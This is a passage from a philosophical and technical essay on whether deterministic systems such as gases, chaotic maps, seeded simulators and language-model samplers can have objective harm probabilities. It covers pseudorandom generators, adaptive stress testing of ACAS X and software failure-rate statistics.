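A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so the air looks evenly spread in nearly all of its possible states, measured by phase-space volume.

This doesn't yet prove that a gas released from the left half will spread out. Because the motion preserves volume, the states that began on the left still have the same tiny volume afterwards, drawn out into fine threads that run through the much larger region of evenly spread states. If we reversed every velocity in one of these states, the gas would return to the left half. To predict that a gas will spread, physicists also assume that the probability of starting in any part of the left-hand region is proportional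 to that part's volume. This is an input measure that Newton's laws don't contain.

Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, argues that this measure can't just express someone's ignorance. "Ice melts in warm water" works as a law because it supports reliable predictions and claims about what would happen to ice that nobody has put in water. Yet some exact states of ice in warm water lead to a larger block of ice in warmer water. Newton's laws work equally well backward in time, so they can't produce this one-way law without the measure. If the measure were only an opinion, the laws of nature would depend on opinions. But if Popper and Lewis are right that determinism rules out objective chances between 0 and 1, the measure can only be an opinion. Loewer calls this the paradox of deterministic probabilities.

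### What could give the measure its authority

One answer identifies the probability of a state with the fraction of time the system spends in it over the long run. A system is *ergodic* if, for almost every starting state, the fraction of time it spends in a region over an infinite run equals that region's share of the available volume. In an ergodic gas of ten particles, all ten would be in the left half of the container 1/1,024 of the time. On this view, the probability is a fact about the motion, so it is compatible with determinism.

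Loewer objects that most systems can't be shown to be ergodic, and some can be shown not to be. Even when a system is ergodic, it isn't clear why its average over infinite time should matter at a particular moment. Suppose a bouncing ball spends 20% of its time in one corner of a box. Someone who knows only this average might assign a 20% probability to finding it there, but that relies on the principle of indifference. In practice, we usually know more, such as where the ball was a second ago. The definition also says "almost every", which means all states except a set of zero volume, so it already relies on the measure it was supposed to justify. The delivery robot also has no infinite run to average over, because its run ends at a customer's door or in a collision.

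Goldstein and his colleagues, whose work Loewer discusses, took a different approach for Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory. They think probabilities belong to repeatable experiments, and nobody can repeat the universe, so they use the measure only to say which starting states are *typical*. A behaviour, such as ice melting, is typical if all but a tiny share of starting states lead to it. This needs less than a full probability distribution, since the same shares are tiny under many measures. Typicality can also yield rates. If seeds get equal weight, a typical series of a million robot deliveries has about 2,000 collisions.

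A set of states can be tiny on one measure and large on another, and the actual state might belong to it anyway. Loewer raises the related objection that the principle of indifference would make falling entropy overwhelmingly improbable even in a world where entropy had always fallen. A typicality measure chosen without regard to what actually happens would do the same.

People also prepare gases in different ways, and each method may produce its own distribution of starting states. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Werndl reports this as a common objection to simply assuming the volume measure. She suggests the method of arbitrary functions as a remedy, but the mathematics is so difficult that nobody has proved it applies to realistic gases.

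David Albert, a philosopher of physics, puts the measure at the beginning of the universe. His statistical mechanics consists of Newton's laws, the claim that the universe began in a special low-entropy macrostate, and a uniform probability distribution over the exact states compatible with that macrostate. Loewer combines this with Lewis's view that the laws are the best summary of everything that happens. The distribution takes only a sentence to state and explains much about how ice, smoke and gases behave, so it belongs among the laws. It is objective because the best summary depends on what actually happens, not on anyone's beliefs. A history of falling entropy, for example, would have a different best summary.

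Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, also defend chances of this general kind as compatible with determinism. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) goes further and treats a measure over states as indispensable to a deterministic theory. A theory might need one because Newton's laws allow ice to grow in warm water from some starting state, so without a measure, even observing this wouldn't count against the theory.

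The usual objection is that a summary can't explain the events it summarises. If the distribution is a law partly because ice melts, it is hard to see how it could also explain why ice melts. Defenders can reply that the distribution explains melting ice and spreading smoke by showing how they fit one pattern, but many philosophers want an explanation to do more than that.

A probability also belongs in the best summary only if it makes the summary shorter. The distribution does this for a gas of 10¹⁹ molecules, whose exact state would be impossibly long to list. The robot's seed takes only 16 binary digits, so a summary of one delivery can give the seed as 40,961 and doesn't need a probability. A list of seeds for 100,000 deliveries would take 1.6 million digits, so "all seeds occur about equally often" might be a better summary, provided that no short rule generated the list. The resulting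 chance would be a feature of that series of deliveries, and another operator's series could have a different chance.

### A single chance event at the beginning

Heather Demarest reads Albert and Loewer's distribution more literally in *The Universe Had One Chance* (2016). In her view, the universe began with a genuine chance event, and every other probability in a deterministically evolving world derives from it. She thinks we have good evidence that this event happened and of what it was like. McCoy replies in *The Universe Never Had a Chance* (2018) that we have no such evidence.

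McCoy (2018), in *Did the Universe Have a Chance?*, also questions placing the chance event at the beginning of the universe. According to McCoy, the standard big bang model has no first moment, just as there is no smallest positive number. In an otherwise deterministic world, a chance event at any time would fix the whole history, so a later moment would work equally well. One could instead place the event outside time, as a random choice among complete histories, but then it wouldn't be part of the universe, and one could truthfully say that the universe itself involved no chance.

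McCoy argues more broadly that adding an initial chance event doesn't reconcile chance with determinism, because a theory with indeterministic laws at one moment and deterministic laws at all others is indeterministic as a whole. *No Chances in a Deterministic World* (McCoy 2019) concludes that either statistical mechanics is an indeterministic theory or its probabilities aren't chances. McCoy also doesn't think the randomness has to be in the starting state, and *An Alternative Interpretation of Statistical Mechanics* (McCoy 2018) associates it with the quantities that people observe instead.

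The argument has force against Demarest, who believes in a real chance event. It is less effective against those who accept chances relative to a level of description, because they deny that chance requires randomness in the fundamental laws.

A simulator can have a kind of event that is highly speculative in cosmology. Someone or something picks the seed outside simulated time, and that choice fixes the whole simulated history. If a quantum device picks the seed, Demarest's picture, in which every nontrivial chance derives from one event, describes the simulated street well. If an operator types 40,961 out of habit, then by McCoy's argument there is no basis for calling the engineer's 0.2% a chance, unless the operator's choice was itself a matter of chance.

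### Deterministic and random models of the same data

One might hope to settle the matter by looking for randomness in the data. Werndl explains why this can fail, using a simple model of the temperature in London that Edward Lorenz studied in 1964. If today's temperature is m, on a scale from 0 to 30 degrees, tomorrow's is

4m(1 − m/30).

This rule, called the logistic map, is deterministic. Suppose the thermometer shows only which of eight bands the temperature is in. One band runs from about 9.3 to 15 degrees. If today's temperature is in the part of that band below about 12.1, tomorrow's will be between 25.6 and 28.9. If it is in the upper part, tomorrow's will be above 28.9. Under the measure that this map preserves, the two parts are equally probable, so someone who sees only the bands finds two possible bands for tomorrow, each with a probability of one half.

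The same is true of the other seven bands. A random model in which each band has two equally likely successors therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the deterministic rule. With a coarser thermometer, the readings can be indistinguishable from a series of coin tosses. Suppes (1999), in *The noninvariance of deterministic causal models*, also argues that we can't always tell the two kinds of model apart by observation.

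More precise measurements don't necessarily distinguish a deterministic model from a random one. For many deterministic models, including some Newtonian ones, a random model can match to within any chosen precision above zero. In the general result, the two models may still disagree on a set of occasions with a very small probability. Berlanger pointed out that these disagreements could come at regular intervals, which an observer might notice. Werndl accepts the criticism but replies that for several models, including the logistic map, a random model can match without any such exceptions.

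Werndl thinks scientists can often still choose between the models. If they could keep improving their instruments without limit, further detail would favour the deterministic model. With the instruments they have, they can use indirect evidence. The success of other Newtonian models supports a deterministic model that follows from Newton's laws, but not the matching random model. McCoy is less convinced, because it isn't obvious that a more unifying theory is more likely to be true.

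For a simulator, choosing between a deterministic and a random model is easier because an engineer can read the code. Robot logs that look random are therefore weak evidence of chance. The equivalence between the two models also depends on a probability measure over the deterministic model's starting states. Without that measure, neither the logistic map nor a robot simulator implies any probabilities.

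### The doubling map on a computer

A simulator has a finite set of stored states, so the obvious substitute for phase-space volume is to count them, giving each the same weight. If the program's update rule is one-to, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state, it preserves this count just as Newton's laws preserve volume. But many programs merge states by rounding or discarding information.

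The doubling map shows how much difference this can make. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole part, which mathematicians write as

x → 2x mod 1.

On the real numbers, this map preserves the uniform measure. For example, the numbers that land between 0.4 and 0.6 come from the intervals 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8, which also have a total length of 0.2. In binary, the map removes the first digit after the point. A typical real number has endless digits, so there is always another to take its place.

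In List and Pivato's example, a stored number runs out of digits. The number 0.6875, or 0.1011 in binary, becomes 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and then 0, where it stays. With three binary digits, there are eight possible values. If they start out equally probable, their probabilities change as follows.

| Steps | Values still in use | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, … , 0.875 | 1/8 |
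| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Li (2004), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, calculates how many steps a run takes to reach 0 in double precision. If the starting value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its first nonzero binary digit is in the second place on average. Another 52 stored digits follow, ending in one zero on average. The typical run therefore reaches 0 after about 2 + 52 − 1 = 53 steps, and no run takes more than 1,074. List and Pivato's map takes about 54. Li found an average of 54.03 in 1,000 trials.

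Doubling a binary number is exact, so rounding during the run doesn't cause this result. The computer follows a true path of the map, but an extremely unusual one. The numbers it can store have a total length of zero on the real line, so a claim about "almost every starting state" can fail for all of them. The final distribution has all its probability on 0, and the map preserves it, just as the pendulum's dynamics preserve the measure for the pendulum at rest.

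A programmer who didn't know this could make a simulator look much safer than it is. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the robot whenever x is above 0.9, which should happen at about one step in ten. If the simulator runs at 60 steps per second, the pedestrian will typically never step out after the first second. An engineer who ran it for an hour would conclude that the street was almost free of danger.

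### Errors in other chaotic simulations

Few simulators fail this obviously. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems on Digital Computers*, studied multipliers other than 2. They used single precision, which has only about a billion values between 0 and 1, so they could trace where every one ends up. This let them calculate the averages a simulation would give with unlimited time and unlimited starting points, and compare them with the exact answers.

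The results were completely wrong for even multipliers, as with doubling, and nearly right for odd ones. The results for fractional multipliers were the most misleading, because they looked plausible but had errors of up to 7.5% for 3/2 and 14% for 4/3. The true map for 3/2 has cycles of every length from three steps upwards, but the computer's version has only ten cycles, the longest of which takes 11,050 steps.

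Scientists often defend chaotic simulations with the *shadowing lemma*, by which a computed path stays close to some true path under certain conditions. Boghosian and colleagues reply that the true path may be unrepresentative, as it is for doubling. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) raises the same question about another chaotic map, and reports that its longest computed cycle grows with the square root of the number of available values. If that held for a simulator with a single double-precision variable, the longest cycle would last around two billion steps, or about a year at 60 steps per second. A driving simulator has many variables and therefore far more states, which makes short cycles less of a worry.

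But the statistics can go wrong long before a run starts repeating. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed all the stored values of four chaotic maps. For the logistic map in single precision, more than 99.9% of the states had become unreachable after 100 steps, because rounding had merged paths that should have stayed separate. An ordinary average may still be accurate after this loss, but a harm that occurs in one state in a million could disappear or become much more common, depending on which states are left.

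Ah-Weng and Coveney measured error as the average distance that probability would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to give the correct distribution. When they started the logistic map from a uniform distribution, the error in the running average fell to about 0.0005 after 95 steps, but as the simulation continued it eventually rose to 0.097, about 200 times as large. They suggest using many short runs instead of a few long ones.

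Boghosian and colleagues had argued that no increase in precision would fix the problem. The later results support this, although higher precision can delay the error. When the logistic map started from the correct distribution, the error reached 0.01 after 12 steps with 11 binary digits and after 381 steps with 24. But the final error was smaller with 23 digits than with 24. Random rounding reduced the error in some cases and increased it in others. For one map, the final error with random rounding was about 165 times smaller than with ordinary rounding at 24 digits, but 2.4 times larger at 11.

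These maps are very simple, whereas low precision has given good results in weather and climate models, perhaps because they have so many variables. The question is becoming more urgent as makers of AI chips increasingly favour low-precision arithmetic. Ah-Weng and Coveney also warn that AI models trained on simulated data may inherit its errors.

They also found an effect that matters for the choice of input measure. In the real-number versions of their maps, nearly any smooth starting distribution leads to the same long-run averages. On a computer, the stored states can split into separate groups, each leading to its own cycle. The designer's choice of starting distribution then affects the averages however long the simulation runs.

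### Whether a law of physics can supply the probability

Some simulators take their starting distribution from physics. A chemist who simulates a gas can draw the particles' initial positions and velocities from the distribution that statistical mechanics gives for the real gas. Experiments support that distribution. As long as the arithmetic keeps the statistics accurate, the computer is calculating physical probabilities, and they are good evidence about the gas.

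The robot's simulated street is different because its designer decided where the pedestrians start and how often they cross. If Albert and Loewer are right, their distribution implies a probability for every movement of every pedestrian on a real street, but nobody can calculate it, and the designer didn't use it. If she raises the crossing rate from two a minute to ten, the collision rate may rise sharply even though the laws of physics and the robot stay the same. Her figure can still describe a real street if she has counted pedestrians there, but then the evidence for it is her counts.

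The volume measure can't assign probabilities to seeds, because it applies to the positions and momenta of particles, including those in the computer's chips, and a seed is neither. If Albert and Loewer are right, their distribution gives a probability to the physical event of an operator typing 40,961, and so to the simulated collision that follows. That probability depends on the operator and not on the rules of the simulated street. A law of physics can therefore give simulated events probabilities, but only through the real process that picks the starting state, which in most simulators is another algorithm.

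## Random seeds and pseudo-random numbers

That algorithm is usually a pseudo-random number generator, and a language model's sampler uses one for nearly every token. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through one sampling step for an imaginary customer-support agent handling a refund. Their simplified example has only four possible next tokens, each standing for a whole action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0, and denying the request −1.0.

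A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For looking up the order, this gives

12.18 / (12.18 + 3.86 + 2.72 + 0.37) ≈ 0.637.

The sampler then lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. The generator supplies a number r between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token whose stretch contains r. The last stretch, from about 0.981 to 1, corresponds to denying the request, so the agent denies it when r falls there.

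The sampler divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. A low temperature gives the highest-scoring token a longer stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, and a high temperature makes the stretches more equal. The same pseudo-random number r can therefore select different tokens at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Action if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
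| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | Escalate |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | Ask |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | Deny |

Many operators also use *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95% and a temperature of 1, the first three actions reach that total, so the agent can't deny the request at this step, whatever the seed.

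With truly random numbers, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harm requires the agent to deny the request (1.9%) and then close the customer's account (say 10%), its probability is about 0.19%. The sampler's design specifies numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose an input measure for them. The weights then determine the harm probability, given the prompt, the settings and the agent's surroundings.

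In practice, a generator computes the numbers from a seed. Python's standard generator, started from seed 42, gives 0.6394 first. At temperature 1, that is just past the end of the first stretch, so the agent escalates the case, and it will do so every time the generator starts from seed 42.

Hydari and Iqbal prove by induction that the seed fixes the rest of the text too. Two copies of a model with the same weights, prompt, settings and generator state compute the same probabilities and receive the same r, so they pick the same token. Both add it to their text, and their generators move to the same next state. The copies therefore match again, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The proof assumes that equal texts give equal scores, but rounding can make the scores differ on a shared server. It also covers only the text, so the same seed can lead to a different result if the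 agent looks something up on a web page that has changed since the last run.

### Three ways to choose a seed

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that a deterministic description of a language model must include the method for setting the seed. That method also determines what a harm probability means.

The delivery robot's 0.2% best fits the description of an objective probability when a hardware entropy source supplies a fresh seed for each run and produces all seeds equally often. The harm probability then equals the proportion of seeds that lead to a collision.

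Suppose instead that the seed is the number of seconds since midnight, starting again from 0 after 65,535, and the robot always leaves between 9:00 and 9:10. It then uses only 600 consecutive seeds. If the colliding seeds are scattered at random, there is about a 30% probability that none falls among those 600 and the robot never collides. Each colliding seed among the 600 adds about 0.17 percentage points to the collision rate, if all departure times in the window are equally common. If the clock counts milliseconds, it runs through all the seeds about nine times in ten minutes, so the collision rate is close to 0.2% for any spread of departure times that is smooth on the scale of a minute.

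Seeding from a clock can also make robots' collisions correlated, which an average collision rate doesn't show. Two robots that start in the same second get the same seed, so under identical conditions either both collide or neither does.

Researchers often use counters to set seeds because this makes results repeatable. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) runs eight simulated environments in parallel and seeds each one by adding its number, from 0 to 7, to a base seed such as 8 or 16. With a counter, the harm rate is the share of seeds reached so far that are harmful, and anyone who knows the count can work out the next run in advance.

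The last policy is to use one seed for every run. The same paper uses seed 0 whenever it evaluates a language model. For a given prompt and surroundings, the harm probability is then 0 or 1. Different prompts can still give different outcomes, but the resulting rate comes from the mix of prompts and can mislead. Suppose an evaluator gives the support agent 1,000 refund requests that all produce roughly the scores above, and restarts the generator from seed 42 each time. The first number is always 0.6394, so no run opens with a denial, whereas about 19 would with fresh seeds.

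People can end up using only a few seeds without intending to. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes models that write and run a short Python program when asked to choose something at random. The programs usually set no seed, so according to the paper, all the choices may start from a small set of values. Python normally takes a seed from the operating system's entropy source, so this risk depends largely on where the program runs. One of the paper's prompts gives the model a "random number" to use, 0.6394267984578837, which is the first output of Python's random number generator with seed 42.

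### When pseudo-random numbers are good enough

A fresh physical seed gives an exact proportion, but only for one particular generator. The engineer wants to know whether this proportion matches the harm probability that truly random numbers would give. If it doesn't, the 0.2% may be an artifact of her software library.

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, showed how to stretch a short secret random input into a long sequence of bits that nobody can efficiently predict, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. *The Blum-Micali Generator* describes the general method, which requires a function f that is easy to compute but hard to undo, and a yes-or-no question about a number S that is hard to answer from f(S) alone. The generator starts from a secret S, outputs the answer as a bit, replaces S with f(S) and repeats.

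Blum and Micali's own version relies on the discrete logarithm problem. Raising 3 to the power 4 gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by the prime number 17. Recovering the exponent 4 from the remainder 13 is easy here, but nobody knows how to do this efficiently on an ordinary computer when the prime has hundreds of digits. Anyone who could efficiently predict the generator's next bit with better than 50-50 success could also solve this problem efficiently.

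Unpredictable bits turn out to be good for much more than keeping secrets. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that if no efficient method can predict the next bit, then no efficient test of any kind can tell the sequence from a truly random one, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain. This property is *computational indistinguishability*. Here a test is any program D that reads n bits and answers 1 or 0. Let G be a generator that turns a seed s of k bits into n bits. G is secure against tests of length t, with error ε (epsilon), if every test that takes at most t steps satisfies

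| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(R) = 1] | ≤ ε,

where s is a uniformly random seed and R is a string of n truly random bits. Pr stands for probability.

In what follows, p(seeds) is the proportion of seeds that lead to harm, and p(random) is the probability of harm if the system used truly random bits.

1. Build a test that takes n bits, runs the whole simulation with them as its random numbers, and answers 1 if the run ends in harm.
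2. Given the generator's output for a random seed, the test answers 1 with probability p(seeds). Given truly random bits, it answers 1 with probability p(random).
3. The test takes as long as the simulation plus the check for harm. If that is at most t steps, the definition applies, so p(seeds) and p(random) differ by at most ε.

If they differed by more, the simulation could be used to break the generator. Finzi and colleagues use the same reasoning for quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran measurably slower on pseudo-random numbers, timing it would be an efficient way to tell them from truly random ones.

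The error from using pseudo-random numbers instead of truly random ones can be tiny. Suppose a generator has a 128-bit seed and the best attack on it is to guess seeds. A test with time for 10¹⁸ guesses would find the right seed with a probability of about 10¹⁸ / 2¹²⁸, or 3 in 10²¹. For a simulated delivery that takes 10¹⁸ steps, the harm probability over seeds could then differ from the truly random one by at most about that much, which is negligible even compared with a harm probability of one in a million.

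The result holds whether the harmful seeds are scattered or clustered, because every seed is equally likely. Nor does the simulation have to be simple. The robot's network can be as complicated as its designers like, as long as running it takes fewer steps than breaking the generator. (The test has the network's weights built in, so the generator must also be secure against tests that carry that much prepared data. The definition Finzi and colleagues use allows for prepared data of this kind.)

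An engineer who runs many simulations from one long stream of numbers can apply the same argument to the whole batch. The test now runs all 500 deliveries and outputs 1 if there are no collisions, which takes 500 times as long. If the generator is secure against tests that run that long, the probability of no collisions over random seeds is within ε of the probability with true randomness.

### Where the guarantee runs out

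Nobody has proved that any practical generator is secure in this sense. Existing security proofs assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, which most cryptographers believe but cannot prove. *Paradigms for Unconditional Pseudorandom Generators* surveys generators that don't need this assumption, but they fool only restricted kinds of test, such as certain shallow circuits. A driving simulator that contains a neural network is not known to be one of these restricted tests.

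Most simulators use generators that nobody believes to be cryptographically secure. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* lists the defaults in three widely used tools: Mersenne Twister in Python, PCG in the numerical library NumPy, and Philox for graphics processors in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Their designers aimed for speed and good statistical properties. After seeing 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs of Mersenne Twister, an observer can calculate its internal state and predict every later output. That calculation has no obvious connection with a simulated pedestrian stepping off a kerb, so the collision rate is probably about right, and only a remarkable flaw would turn a true rate of 1% into AISI's 12%. But this judgement is based on past experience, which includes few simulations of harms that happen once in a million runs.

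Seed length is a harder limit. If seeds have 32 bits and all are equally likely, every harm probability is a multiple of

1 / 2³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 2.3 in ten billion. A harm with a true probability of one in a trillion comes out as either 0 or at least 230 times too large. For the robot's 16-bit seeds the smallest nonzero value is about 15 in a million, so its simulator cannot represent a one-in-a-million collision at all. Text runs into the limit quickly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens. From one prompt, 32-bit seeds can reach at most 4.3 billion of them. Ordinary sampling gives every continuation some probability, yet nearly all of them have a probability of exactly 0 over the seeds.

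Short seeds also make security impossible. A test can store a table of the 65,536 sequences that the robot's generator can produce and output 1 if its input is in the table. It outputs 1 for every pseudo-random sequence and almost never for a long random one, so ε is close to 1 for any test with enough memory for the table. The robot's count may still be a fair estimate. If the 65,536 sequences resemble a random sample of all possible sequences, the number of collisions should typically be within about 11 of what true randomness would give, so another generator might have produced 120 or 142 instead of 131. An advantage of short seeds is that the engineer can try them all. With 32-bit seeds and one second per run, this would take 1,000 computers about 50 days.

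The definition also assumes that the seed is random and secret, so it doesn't cover seeds 0, 1, 2 and 3. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, another machine-learning library, produces its pseudo-random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A company that uses a counter for its seeds could fix this in a similar way, by encrypting each run number with a secure cipher and a single random secret key, and using the result as the seed. No efficient test could distinguish those seeds from independent random ones, and the company could still replay any run from its number.

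### Searching for a harmful seed

Someone who chooses a simulator's seed can choose the outcome, and some engineers do this deliberately. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for seeds that would make prototypes of ACAS X fail. ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They counted a failure whenever two simulated aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

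The prototype was a sealed program whose internal state the search couldn't read or set, but the search could set the simulator's seed, and it chose a new one at every time step. Each seed fixed what the pilots did next when they weren't following an instruction. The search could return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that had led to it, then try different ones from there. It earned a large reward for a near-collision, lost points according to how far apart the aircraft had stayed, and earned more for manoeuvres that pilots are likely to make. Choosing a seed at each step let the search build on promising beginnings, whereas a search over one seed per run would have had little to guide it, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated runs.

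Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs each, and found near-collisions in 18 of them. In a separate comparison, ordinary random sampling found no near-collisions in the same computing time as the search. The 18% is not the probability of a near-collision in flight, as figures from ordinary sampling of a later prototype show.

| How the runs were chosen | Encounters | Near-collisions |
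|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, LLCEM set | 5,956,128 | 0.017% |
| Random sampling, SAVAL set | 75,173,906 | 0.036% |
| Random sampling, SA01 set | 100,000 | 1.9% |
| Search over seeds, earlier prototype | 100 | 18% |

The first three rows cover the same version of the same system, but their values differ by a factor of about 100 because the sets contain different mixes of encounters. The last row instead shows whether the search could find any sequence of seeds that leads to a bad outcome. When the search found none, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether any existed.

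Most of the near-collisions in the two-aircraft searches required manoeuvres that pilots almost never make, such as a sudden dive towards a passing aircraft. The three-aircraft searches were more useful because they found rare cases in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and were told to fly at the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. A safety case needs findings like this as well as rates, because a rate of 0.017% doesn't show what to repair.

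Later work applies the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adds a reward for more severe failures. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) uses the same kind of tree search to plan reliability tests, and fixes the search's random numbers with one seed so that engineers can replay the entire search.

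A developer can just as easily search for seeds that produce no collisions. At the robot's collision rate, about 37% of 500-run batches have none. A developer who repeats the batch with new seeds until this happens will need fewer than three attempts on average, and can then publish the seeds as proof that the result is reproducible. An outside evaluator can prevent this by supplying the seed after the developer has handed over the system. If neither side trusts the other, each can commit to a secret number before both reveal them. They then add the two numbers, wrapping around to 0 after the largest seed. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one side chose its number uniformly at random and neither knew the other's number when choosing.

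### Randomness relative to a computing budget

John von Neumann joked in 1951 that anyone who tries to produce random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". A strict definition of randomness, due to Per Martin-Löf, supports him. It counts a sequence as random, roughly, if no much shorter program can produce it. The output of a generator never meets this definition, because the generator and its seed are such a program. Finzi and colleagues think this definition misses what makes generators useful, and they measure randomness relative to an observer with limited computing time.

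Finzi and colleagues use a measure called *time-bounded entropy*. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to possible data within a given time, they take the one that minimizes its own length plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. That average number of bits is the time-bounded entropy. It measures what remains unpredictable after an observer has found whatever patterns the time allows. If a secure generator stretches 128 random bits into a million, the output's ordinary Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, because only the seed is uncertain. They prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for any observer restricted to efficient methods.

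In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to predictions about individual cases, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. They leave open whether such outcomes are random or determined. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient method can distinguish the two groups. Dwork and colleagues argue that 1/2 is then the best prediction anyone can feasibly make for each patient. To judge a set of predictions, they give a test either a patient's real outcome or one drawn at random using the predicted probability. The predictions pass if, for every test in a chosen class, the probability that the test outputs 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases.

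In the robot example, whether a prediction passes depends on the class of tests. Suppose each delivery is labeled with its seed and the predicted probability of collision is 0.2% for every delivery. A test with enough computation to run the simulator can compute the real outcome and output 1 whenever the outcome it is given differs. It never outputs 1 for real outcomes, but it does so for about 0.4% of outcomes drawn from the prediction, since either the drawn outcome or the real one may be the collision. The prediction therefore fails if ε is below 0.4%. It may still pass if the tests can do only a brief computation on the seed.

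The allowed error, ε, must be small when harm is rare. With ε at 1%, a prediction that no delivery will ever collide would also pass. A meaningful test of predictions about a one-in-a-million harm needs ε well below one in a million. In the simpler versions of the definition, Dwork and colleagues can always construct predictions that pass, however complicated nature is, but their bound on the size of the predicting program grows with 1/ε², which is more than a trillion for such a small ε. They also distinguish tests by how much information they use, from outcomes alone up to the predictor's full code. They take their results as a reason to let auditors query a risk-scoring program instead of just reading its past scores.

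Whether any of this makes a harm probability objective depends on whether the seed is known. The first case is a seed that is random and not yet drawn. Whether a generator withstands every test of a given length is a mathematical fact. If someone breaks it next year with a test of that length, it was never secure. The gap between p(seeds) and p(random) is also a fact about the program, and computing budgets matter only for proving that the gap is small. The harm probability is also stable, because swapping one secure generator for another changes it by no more than the sum of their two errors. Whether it is also a chance depends on how the seed is drawn.

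Once the operator has typed 40,961, the 0.2% figure depends much more on the computing budget. The outcome is as settled as an uncalculated digit of pi, and only people who lack the time to run the program are unable to refute the figure. This dependence on the speed of our computers probably disqualifies the figure as objective by Emery's definition. A defender can correctly answer that "no test of this length can refute 0.2%" is a fact that doesn't vary with anyone's opinion. But for the robot, the relevant length is a single run of the simulator. Because each run takes little compute, the figure is guaranteed while the seed is secret, but anyone who learns the seed can replace it with 0 or 1.

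## Inputs and operating conditions: the dispute over software failure rates

A company can have a machine draw its robot's seeds with equal probability. It can't control what customers type or when pedestrians cross the street this way, so the probabilities of those inputs have to come from how people use the system. Engineers have argued about such probabilities since at least the 1970s, because ordinary programs raise the same problem as neural networks. A program that fails on an input fails every time it gets that input, so it isn't obvious what a failure rate could measure.

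### Why a deterministic program can have a failure rate

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that a program that has failed on an input will keep failing on it until someone removes the fault. But users want to know when the program will next fail. That depends on when it next receives an input that triggers a fault, which usually nobody can predict. Littlewood concludes that design faults in software call for probabilities, as worn parts in hardware do. He finds engineers' usual contrast between "systematic" and "random" failures misleading, because "systematic" describes only how a fault turns an input into a failure.

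Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) put the argument in mathematical form in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. For an input d, let Corr(d) be 1 if the program's output is correct and 0 if it isn't. Corr is deterministic, but the inputs arrive according to a distribution, which software engineers call the *operational profile*. The probability of failure on demand is the total probability, under this profile, of the inputs with Corr(d) = 0. In the notation for harm, this is μ(H), where the input measure μ is the operational profile and the harm set H is the set of failing inputs.

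If every input comes independently from the same profile, the successes and failures form a *Bernoulli process*. They behave like tosses of a biased coin, although all the randomness comes from the choice of input.

A failure rate of this kind applies to a program in a particular setting. Littlewood points out that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that no statistical technique can predict the failure rate in one environment from test results in a different one. In data he cites on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. That figure depends on how IBM's customers used their machines, and a customer with unusual habits might have met one of those faults in the first week.

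### How many clean runs support a claim

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each demand. The probability that it gets through n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough clean demands to make this at most α:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so the required number is

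n ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. For 95%, it is about 3.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

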